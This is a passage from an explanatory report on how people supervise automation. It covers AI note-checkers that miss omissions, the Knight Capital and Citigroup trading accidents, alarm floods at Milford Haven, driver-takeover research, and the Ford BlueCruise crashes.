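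Hospitals might prefer to have a second AI check the first. Fox and colleagues built a test set of notes with known errors and found that AI checkers were good at noticing added or altered facts but barely better than chance at noticing omissions. Asking a checker whether anything was missing gave it nothing specific to look for. Checkers did better when they first listed the transcript's facts and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones, a d′ of only about 1.2.

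The same method caught 85.1% of the real notes from the commercial scribes that had a verified omission. It also flagged 44.2% of the notes in which the earlier audit had found nothing wrong. Some of those flags were probably justified, since the audit could have missed problems, but a doctor would have to check the transcript to find out which.

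## Automated trading at Knight Capital and Citigroup

People who supervise automated trading have much less time to deal with a problem than a doctor who doubts an AI-written note, who can leave it unsigned until she has read the transcript. Trading software may make thousands of trades while its supervisors work out what is wrong. Before an accident at Knight Capital in 2012, automatic emails reported the fault, but nobody was expected to read them. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader received 711 warnings at once and dismissed them.

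### Old code at Knight Capital

Knight was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the accident and settled with the firm, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a routine software update.

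Knight's SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors on 1 August 2012, and Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. To switch on the new code, Knight reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had previously switched on Power Peg.

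Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The change did no harm as long as no order used Power Peg.

In late July 2012, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check, and nobody noticed. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders ran correctly on seven servers but started Power Peg on the eighth. Without its counter, Power Peg kept trading long after it had filled the customers' orders.

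In the roughly 45 minutes the fault lasted, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

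### What Knight's staff could see

The first signs appeared at 8:01 a.m., when some early orders began to set off automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them afterwards to find the fault.

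The SEC thought that Knight could have prevented the accident by making these emails part of its system monitoring. That may be optimistic, because the emails were poorly worded. Someone who opened one would have learned that a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier was disabled, which sounds reassuring. The useful clue was that orders were still calling the function, but probably only someone who knew the program's history would have seen why that mattered.

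Soon after trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up on PMON, their main risk screen. The positions were in an account that temporarily held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. At the average rate at which the unwanted positions grew, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second.

PMON did not display the limit, so staff had to know it already. It also gave no alert when a position exceeded the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these trades were coming from.

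Knight's staff therefore detected the problem early but could not diagnose it. The firm had no procedure for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, who looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a reasonable first step when new software malfunctions. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers as well.

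The pipeline controllers in Michigan had made a similar mistake when they restarted the pumps on a wrong diagnosis. It would have been safer for Knight's staff to disconnect SMARS first and then look for the cause. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. When a broker stops trading, customers' orders go unfilled and the firm is left holding whatever it has bought. But a trading program can be safe while it is switched off, unlike an aircraft in flight.

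Knight had missed a chance to find these weaknesses ten months earlier. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally kept using data from a weekend test after the market reopened, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### A $444 billion basket at Citigroup

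Citigroup's accident began with a typing error at its London trading firm on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm a total of nearly £62 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the morning almost minute by minute.

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of that risk, a trader planned to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. A tool for building baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The order system accepted either a value in dollars or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion across 349 stocks.

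The trader did check the size, but in a field that showed the wrong figure. The field multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price, but the data feed for that price was down. The software used −1 instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

Bainbridge advised that automation should fail in an obvious way, which would have helped here. If the field had been blank, the trader might have looked at another one, but the false figure made the order seem right.

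The order system had hard blocks, which stopped an order and which the trader could not override, and soft blocks, which produced warnings the trader could dismiss. Warnings of both kinds appeared in one pop-up, which on this occasion had 711 lines, 65 for hard blocks and 646 for soft ones. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Reading them all at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling down.

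Most of the lines repeated the same basic problem for different stocks. The warning about the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure for the basket's total value, called the "wave notional". It read, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found".

Traders were also used to this pop-up. In November 2020, a trader in the same business had closed it and sent a basket with the wrong price limits, causing a small loss. That trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Hospital staff learn to discount alarms in much the same way.

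The length of the list does not fully explain the accident. After the trader dismissed the warnings, a second pop-up asked for final confirmation and showed a short table with the number of orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", even though the value was more than 3,000 times too large and was not hidden in a long list. Someone who believes they have already checked an order may treat a final confirmation as a formality. A clearer list of warnings would probably have helped, but this second mistake is a reason to doubt that it would have been enough.

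### The teams monitoring Citigroup's trades

Automatic controls stopped much of the basket, both before and during trading.

| Control | Orders stopped | Orders left |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in the order system | 58, worth $248 billion | 291, worth $196 billion |
| Entry checks in the trading software | 7, worth $7 billion | 284, worth $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | 242, worth $163 billion | 42, worth $24.6 billion |

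These controls stopped or suspended orders for about 94% of the basket's value before anyone at Citigroup recognised the mistake. The trader had also chosen a program that sells gradually over the day, following the usual pattern of trading, which probably limited the damage more than any warning did. By the time the trader cancelled the orders, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what had reached the program. But a European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

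Citigroup also had people watching its automated orders. The team that monitored the firm's own trading desks was on scheduled leave that morning, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. A desk that normally monitored outside clients' orders was covering for it. Within six seconds, 284 alerts appeared in the monitoring system, each for an order worth more than $25 million. The system showed that they all came from a single desk and trader, but the covering desk did not escalate any of them. It was busy with clients asking about the fall in the market, and it called other desks and searched newswires for the cause.

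A second team monitored trading through separate software, which filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. Nobody answered, and the team followed up four hours later. Filtering is a sensible way to handle excessive alerts, but the software should at least report how many it has hidden.

At 09:07, about 11 minutes after the sales began, the trader opened a risk screen for another reason, to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen should have shown a $1.075 billion exposure to a fall in shares. Instead, it showed an $800 million exposure to a rise, which was growing rapidly and concentrated in European shares. The trader went back to the order, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30.

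The trader cancelled the order about three and a half minutes after seeing a surprising number, helped by knowing what the number should have been. The covering desk could see that the orders were large, but did not know that the trader had meant to sell only $58 million. At Knight, PMON had a similar weakness because it displayed the position without the limit. A monitoring screen is much more useful if it shows the expected figure next to the actual one.

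### Alarm floods in process plants

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than operators can deal with them. A well-known example preceded the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. According to its *Why is alarm management an issue?*, staff faced a barrage of alarms for the five hours before the accident.

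The summary in HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several failings that also appeared in the trading accidents. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the operators' screens gave no adequate overview of the process. The large number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down, as Knight's staff did with SMARS.

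Process companies now have detailed guidance on alarms. An association of companies that use industrial equipment first published the best-known guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports a fourth edition. Two international standards, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682, are aligned with the guide, according to Tank Storage's *New Edition of EEMUA 191 Released*.

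Under HSE's principles, every alarm should be useful to the operator, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Knight's emails left plenty of time but required no response. Citigroup's pop-up required a response, and the order would have waited while the trader read the list. But the choice it offered was too crude, because a trader who accepted one soft warning had to accept the rest.

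IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, draws from Milford Haven the lesson that alarms should be limited to the number an operator can effectively monitor. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) tracks this with measures such as critical alarms per operator hour. Averages can hide a flood of alarms, though. Citigroup's 284 alerts arrived in six seconds, but averaged over an eight-hour shift they would come to about one every 100 seconds, which a person might manage. In a university project on two companies' alarm records, Hills found that very frequently repeating alarms also distort performance measures.

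Limiting the number of alarms helps less if the important ones are still hard to find. In May 2018, a client asked Citigroup to move a shareholding from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same 3.5 million shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit.

The desk that handled rejections at first noticed only the rejected purchase. It split the order in two and entered the first part, for 2 million shares, in the closing auction. The auction was over by the time it saw the rejected sale. The unmatched purchase had pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning, a worse result than if the desk had missed both alerts. The monitoring software had not ranked the alerts by size or shown that the two orders belonged together.

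Citigroup could have applied the same idea to the 2022 pop-up by replacing hundreds of warnings about individual stocks with a single line at the top comparing the basket's value with the $100 million soft limit. If the software could not calculate the value, it could have blocked the order until someone supplied the missing price.

### Errors that colleagues catch

*Human factors in financial trading* (Leaver and Reader, 2016) studied both the errors that were caught and those that were missed at an energy trading firm that made about 37,500 deals a year. Over two years, staff filed 750 usable reports of mistakes and other problems, or about one for every 100 deals. Leaver coded the causes in every report, and Reader independently coded half the reports as a check. A report could have more than one cause.

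| Cause | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Slip or lapse, such as a typing error | 61% |
| Poor situation awareness | 51% |
| Poor teamwork | 40% |
| Problem with software or its use | 23% |
| Poor leadership | 14% |
| Poor decision-making | 4% |

About a quarter of the reports involved a fat-finger error, such as typing an extra digit in a price. The firm caught 70% of all the problems before they did any damage. Slips with no other cause were usually among these near misses, while failures were more closely associated with a combination of poor teamwork and poor situation awareness.

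Citigroup's accident fits that pattern because a simple slip got past a check with missing data and a monitoring desk that was covering for another team. The pattern is less certain than it looks, however, because coders may be quicker to find poor awareness in an incident when they know nobody stopped it. People also cannot report mistakes they never notice, so the 1% figure is probably too low, and the reported share of errors the firm caught may be too high.

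Leaver, Griffiths and Reader (2018), in *Near misses in financial trading*, examined 1,000 near misses to see what had stopped the errors from doing harm. Teamwork played a part in 65% and situation awareness in 46%, whatever had caused the error. This is good evidence that colleagues catch many ordinary mistakes, but it may overstate how many they catch compared with software, because staff have little reason to report a typing error that the software has already rejected.

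Leaver (2017) also analysed ten well-known trading accidents in the UK and found problems with safety culture behind every one. The analysis covered only accidents, so it cannot show whether firms that avoided them had a better safety culture.

The speed of trading limits how far these findings apply to a case like Knight's. The energy firm's staff had time to compare a deal with its paperwork or ask a colleague about it. During its accident, Knight made as many trades in 25 seconds as the energy firm made in a year.

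### What automatic limits can do

If someone at Knight had noticed the fault after ten seconds and taken another ten to disconnect SMARS, the system would already have made about 30,000 unwanted trades. An automatic limit can check each order before it leaves the firm, and it works equally well throughout a shift.

Knight needed only a simple check, in which SMARS compared the shares it had traded with the shares the customer had ordered. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS. Knight also had software that automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when their profits or losses crossed a limit, but the firm had not linked a similar control to its total exposure.

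According to HSE's *Control systems*, designers of safety systems typically assume that an operator will fail to act correctly one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred at best.

A second person helps less when both people tend to miss the same problems. If each misses one problem in ten, they will both miss only one in a hundred, provided that their failures are independent. At Citigroup the failures were not entirely independent, because missing market data affected both the trader's check and the warning about the whole basket. Staff leave also weakened the monitoring that morning.

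An automatic limit also has to be set at a useful level. Citigroup's hard block allowed each stock order to be as large as $2 billion. The average order in the intended basket would have been about $166,000. In the mistaken basket, it was about $1.3 billion, nearly 8,000 times too large but still below the limit. After the accident, Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million. With the same typing error, the new limit would have stopped any order meant to be larger than about $33,000.

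The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the firm had not extended it to London. Eleven days after the accident, the firm introduced a $4 billion block there.

That limit would still let through serious errors, such as a $580 million basket that was ten times too large. A much lower limit would catch that mistake but would also obstruct ordinary business at a desk where one client's trade could exceed $1 billion. A firm can use hard blocks for orders that are almost never right and soft blocks for those that need a second look. Soft blocks work only if traders take them seriously, so the firm should monitor how often traders override them. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in 2020 that managers in part of its European share-trading business were not monitoring these overrides.

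Limits can also become outdated. Citigroup's trading software suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the trader placed it. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices jump, the firm raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. This was reasonable at the time because the old setting would have interrupted many legitimate orders. But nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the accident two years later. During the accident, the software suspended only eight of the mistaken orders, and the FCA concluded that the original setting would have stopped more.

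Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction. All 212 of the orders that set off Power Peg were of this kind.

When an automated check fails without warning, the people monitoring the system may assume that nothing is wrong. In January 2021, Citigroup's engineers removed some checks that duplicated others, and a software bug also switched off a check for repeated orders. Four months later, the firm's software began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the check that should have triggered one was off. The exchange noticed the abnormal orders, and the software had generated more than a million by the time Citigroup stopped them.

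People can also weaken a limit by changing its settings. Over 14 months, traders in another part of Citigroup changed the maximum size in an automatic quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Of these changes, 31 raised the limit.

Even a well-set limit may leave the final decision to a person. Citigroup's monitoring staff could release suspended orders back to the market, and anyone who did so without finding out why the software had stopped them would undo its protection. A limit triggered by mistake can also leave a firm exposed if it blocks only one side of a planned trade, such as the sale meant to offset a purchase.

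### Current rules for trading firms

The main US requirement is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. As the SEC applied it to Knight in 2013, the rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders from exceeding credit or capital limits and block mistaken orders, including duplicates and those with an unreasonable price or size. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

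A screen that shows a position after the trade is not enough to satisfy this rule. Knight broke the rule partly because PMON could not stop an order from going out.

Under British requirements, as regulators described them in 2024, firms must test their trading systems before using them and set controls on the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. They must monitor trading in real time, have enough trained staff, be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately, and assess their systems every year.

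The Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms to use hard blocks against typing errors and to connect their systems so that orders do not slip through gaps between them. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following a trade through all of them. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator, the Citigroup case was the regulator's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA said it expected other firms to check that their controls suited the speed and complexity of the markets.

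These rules generally leave the exact thresholds to each firm, which makes sense because a normal order for a large bank could ruin a small broker. But the thresholds must still be effective. The FCA counted Citigroup's $2 billion block among its failings because the threshold was too high.

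## Taking back control of a car in simulators and on test tracks

When automation fails in a car at motorway speed, someone still has to steer, whereas a trading firm can shut off a faulty program and look for the cause afterwards. How much notice the driver gets depends on the kind of automation. The usual scale comes from SAE International, an engineering association, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation).

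At Level 2, or partial driving automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. If the car fails to recognise an obstacle, it may give no warning, so the driver has to spot it herself. At Level 3, the car monitors the road, so she may read or watch a film. When the car meets a situation it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound. She then has to catch up with traffic she has not been following and resume control before time runs out.

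| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Registers the request or the hazard | First eye movement away from another task |
| Look | Turns to the road | First glance at the road |
| Understand | Works out what is wrong and what to do | Mirror and shoulder checks, as a rough sign |
| Grip | Gets hands and feet to the controls | Hands touching the wheel |
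| Act | Steers or brakes | First deliberate steering or braking |
| Stabilise | Brings the car safely under control | Sharpness of the manoeuvre, position in the lane |

The steps can overlap, and a frightened driver may brake before understanding the situation. Takeover time usually means the time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, to the first deliberate steering or braking, so it does not measure how well the driver handles the car afterwards.

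### Five seconds or seven

An early experiment by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), *Take over! How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, measured both. Thirty-two BMW employees rode in a moving simulator at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it alerted them. After about 15 minutes, while the driver was doing a task on a screen, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment. Half the drivers were five seconds (about 170 metres) from the crash, and half were seven seconds from it. Another group drove the same route manually, without a warning sound.

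| Group | Drivers analysed | Average peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 seconds | 15 | 0.69 g |
| Automated, 7 seconds | 13 | 0.58 g |
| Manual, 5 seconds | 5 | 0.29 g |
| Manual, 7 seconds | 8 | 0.18 g |

Acceleration here combines braking and swerving, and 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. On a wet road, the tyres could lose their grip at 0.69 g.

Drivers given five seconds' warning began braking after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds began after 3.1. Takeover time does not measure how well drivers responded, however. Three drivers in the five-second group made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. In both groups, only a minority of those who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. This caused no collisions in the simulator because no car was in the blind spot.

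Braking requires much less understanding than changing lanes, and Gold and colleagues interpret the heavy braking as a way to gain time to decide. Their results also suggest that having less time is only part of the problem. Drivers taking over from automation with seven seconds' warning had about as much time left after reacting as manual drivers with five, yet their manoeuvres were about twice as sharp. This comparison is rough, because the manual group is very small and one of its members changed lanes before the crash was visible. It fits the idea that a driver who has been following the traffic already knows where there is room.

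### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds. The spread shows how much the experiments differed, and drivers within each experiment also varied.

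To find what lengthens takeover time, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Average added time |
|---|---|
| Visual warning alone, against sound or vibration* | 1.41 s |
| Long time available, against short | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device, against hands free | 1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against alert with no other task* | 1.19 s |
| First takeover, against second | 1.00 s |
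| No takeover request, against a request | 0.58 s |
| Other traffic, against none* | 0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | 0.29 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Drivers using handheld devices seem to be slower largely because they have to move their arms back to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Drivers also respond more slowly when they are given more time. The longest average takeover time, nearly 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Drivers may use the extra seconds to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slower takeover can be better. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers enough time instead of trying to make them react faster.

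A designer cannot assume that 2.72 seconds plus a margin is a safe warning time, because the drivers who crash are likely to be the slowest, and a person who has fallen asleep may take far longer than any average. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, make the same objection to designing for the average driver. Some of the averages are also too low because they leave out people who never responded.

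Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, so they may hurry less. Zhang and colleagues think simulators can still show whether a condition makes drivers faster or slower, even if the exact times don't match those on a real road.

Another difficulty is that many of the takeovers were not the driver's first, because 92 of the studies tested the same people in several conditions. A car owner might receive her first urgent request to take over after months of uneventful driving, which a simulator session of an hour or two cannot reproduce.

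### Drivers who expected the car to act

At Level 2, drivers are supposed to make up for the lack of a warning by watching the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, on a Swedish track with 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve driving automation. Each participant's car followed another at about 70 km/h for half an hour. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the test car would reach it. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle earlier, from a bend 14 seconds away from it.

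In the first experiment, the researchers asked 30 people to supervise a "self-driving car" and gave them no reminders. More than a third looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a stretch. One was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. Only six steered away from it, but nobody hit it because the test car braked automatically.

The remaining 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Sixteen had read a two-page manual on their responsibilities and the car's limits. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road and showed what to do about them. All 76 received reminders when they looked away too much, and 30 also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

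| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes and hands | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on groups were holding the wheel shortly beforehand. The groups were too small to show whether one combination was safer than another.

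Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to act. Many said they had trusted it or had realised too late that it would not respond. The drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 among the others. They had apparently given more weight to half an hour of smooth driving than to their training. This is closer to automation bias than to complacency, because a driver who sees the bag and waits has checked the road but takes the car's inaction as a sign that she needn't act.

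That explanation probably does not cover every crash. Among the 60 trained drivers, six of the 16 who crashed had glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Some who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the lead car swerved. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, when trust was an easy explanation for having done nothing. A few pointed out that hitting the object in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous.

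The obstacle tests also had no group driving by hand, so they cannot show how many of the crashes were due to automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study that compared the two, found that drivers using Level 2 made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, with less time left before a collision. Most people driving by hand responded before they were forced to.

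### Forty minutes of watching

Victor's drivers faced a single obstacle at the end of half an hour, which provides little evidence of how detection changes during a drive. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) gave people many hazards to find over 40 minutes. The simulated car drove itself past vehicles stopped at junctions. The automation could not detect when one was in a dangerous position, so the driver had to press a button whenever this happened. According to the press release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning. They also tended to react more slowly as the drive went on, and found the task difficult and stressful.

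Greenlee's team then tested whether drivers were overloaded or bored. Drivers worn out by watching need rest or an easier task, while bored drivers may need more to do. In this second experiment, sixty students passed a stopped vehicle every two or four seconds, the same rates as the sounds in Parasuraman's 1979 listening experiment. For some students the vehicles alternated between the left and right sides of the road, and for others the side was random. Each vehicle was visible for only a third of a second, and about one in 19 stuck out into the lane by 38 centimetres.

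Students caught fewer hazards when the vehicles came faster and when the students could not predict the side. Detection also fell over time, mostly between the first and second ten-minute periods. False alarms fell too, so part of the decline came from students becoming more cautious about reporting hazards, probably because hazards had been about twice as common during practice. But their sensitivity also declined somewhat.

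The researchers took these results as support for the overload theory. As in the older vigilance experiments, boredom does not easily explain the harm done by a faster rate. The evidence about the decline over time is weaker. Detection dropped by 20% in the most demanding version and 6% in the easiest, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students also rated the easy and hard versions as about equally tiring.

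Some vigilance tasks are unlike real driving, in which people rarely have to judge the position of a parked car every two seconds. Cabrall et al. (2016) reviewed experiments on driving vigilance and found little overlap with the classic laboratory tasks in which vigilance declines over time. A driver on a quiet motorway may have too little to do, while one among merging lorries may have too much. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload, visual behavior and engagement*, note that either extreme can impair vigilance. This seems more plausible than a single explanation for all road conditions.

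In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan on real roads, with and without Level 2 automation. Responses on an added detection task worsened more over time when the automation was on, so the greater decline with automation is not just a product of simulators. Results also differed between cars, which the researchers attributed to the design of the displays and controls. An added task measures how readily a driver responds to a prompt, which may not match how quickly she would notice a stopped lorry.

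### Six kinds of remedy

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues, 2019) sorted recommendations from influential research on automation in driving and other fields into six families. A single study's recommendations could fall into several families.

| Remedy | Example | Studies recommending it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Skip Level 2 | Under about 5% |
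| Reduce it | Automate for shorter periods, or automate less | About 50% |
| Change how the driver experiences it | Have the driver and car steer together | Under about 20% |
| Shape behaviour | Train, select or reward drivers | About 50% |
| Support the driver's thinking | Make the car's state and limits easier to understand | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Fit the support to the road and traffic | About 70% or more |

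The percentages show how popular each suggestion is among researchers, which is a poor guide to what works. Researchers who study how to improve supervision are also unlikely to recommend abolishing it.

Training and better explanations may not be enough, since more than a quarter of the Volvo drivers hit an object on the road even though they had just been taught about such objects. Better training might help more, for example by letting drivers experience the car's failure to brake. But one bad experience may not be enough either. The 16 drivers who had only read the manual had also felt their car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before they encountered the bag. Six of them did not steer it back, and five later hit the bag.

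Reducing the role means giving the driver regular turns at the wheel, much as Parasuraman's team did with the engine gauges. The timing of these turns matters. Cabrall's team describes an experiment by Scallen and colleagues in which people switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. They performed better with shorter cycles, but had to work harder. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues found that people controlled the car better when the car handed back control at fixed intervals than when it did so because they had looked away.

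Banks and colleagues filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot on the road and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. They argued that a person should either drive or have no part in driving. This would rule out Level 2 and Level 3, which both rely on the driver as a backup. Manufacturers would have to give up systems they already sell, or wait until their cars could handle every situation on a given road. The industry has instead kept Level 2 and added alerts, and in some cars cameras, to check that drivers are paying attention.

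Shared control keeps the driver involved in steering. Mulder and colleagues built a steering wheel that let the driver feel the car's suggested steering but still required the driver to supply some of the force. In a simulator, this improved safety and made steering steadier. The psychologist Donald Norman went further and suggested making a car seem less capable than it is, so that people stay alert. That risks the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned about.

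A person can also drive while the automation acts as a backup. Janssen found that people in a simulator kept to their lane better with this arrangement than when the automation drove and handed control back to them. The car then does the continuous monitoring, which people do poorly. It can still only prevent accidents that its sensors detect. If it could not recognise a garbage bag, the driver would have to avoid it herself, but she would already be steering.

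## Driver attention in the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, while a camera checks that they are watching the road. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

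The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but cannot make rules, examined both crashes. Its report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), shows failed supervision in unusual detail because both cars recorded where the driver seemed to be looking in the last five seconds before the crash.

### How the camera judges attention

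The camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Software uses the position of her head and eyes to assign her gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument display, the central screen or the footwell. It counts her as watching the road only when her gaze is assigned to the windshield.

When the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds in a row, the car shows a warning on the instrument display and sounds a chime. If she is looking at that display, the first warning is silent and the chime follows three seconds later. If she still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert she can feel. Finally, it brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

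The five-second timer resets whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the windshield, even for 0.2 seconds. In principle, she could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for a whole journey without an alert. She would be looking away 96% of the time, and at 75 mph she would travel about 160 metres between glances.

Ford designed BlueCruise's driver-facing camera to detect distraction. The camera does not check for drowsiness or drunkenness, and it cannot detect whether the driver has understood what is in front of them.

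### San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 and following directions to a charging station. A Honda had stopped ahead of him in the middle lane. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda's driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times that at which Texas presumes intoxication.

The road was straight and had street lighting, and the Honda was in clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 75 mph. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. The table shows where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds.

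| Looking at | For | Ford's timer afterwards | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver looked away for four of the five seconds, but the timer never exceeded 1.6 seconds. The software classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. None of his glances at the screen was unusually long. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, recommends that a glance at an in-car device last no more than two seconds.

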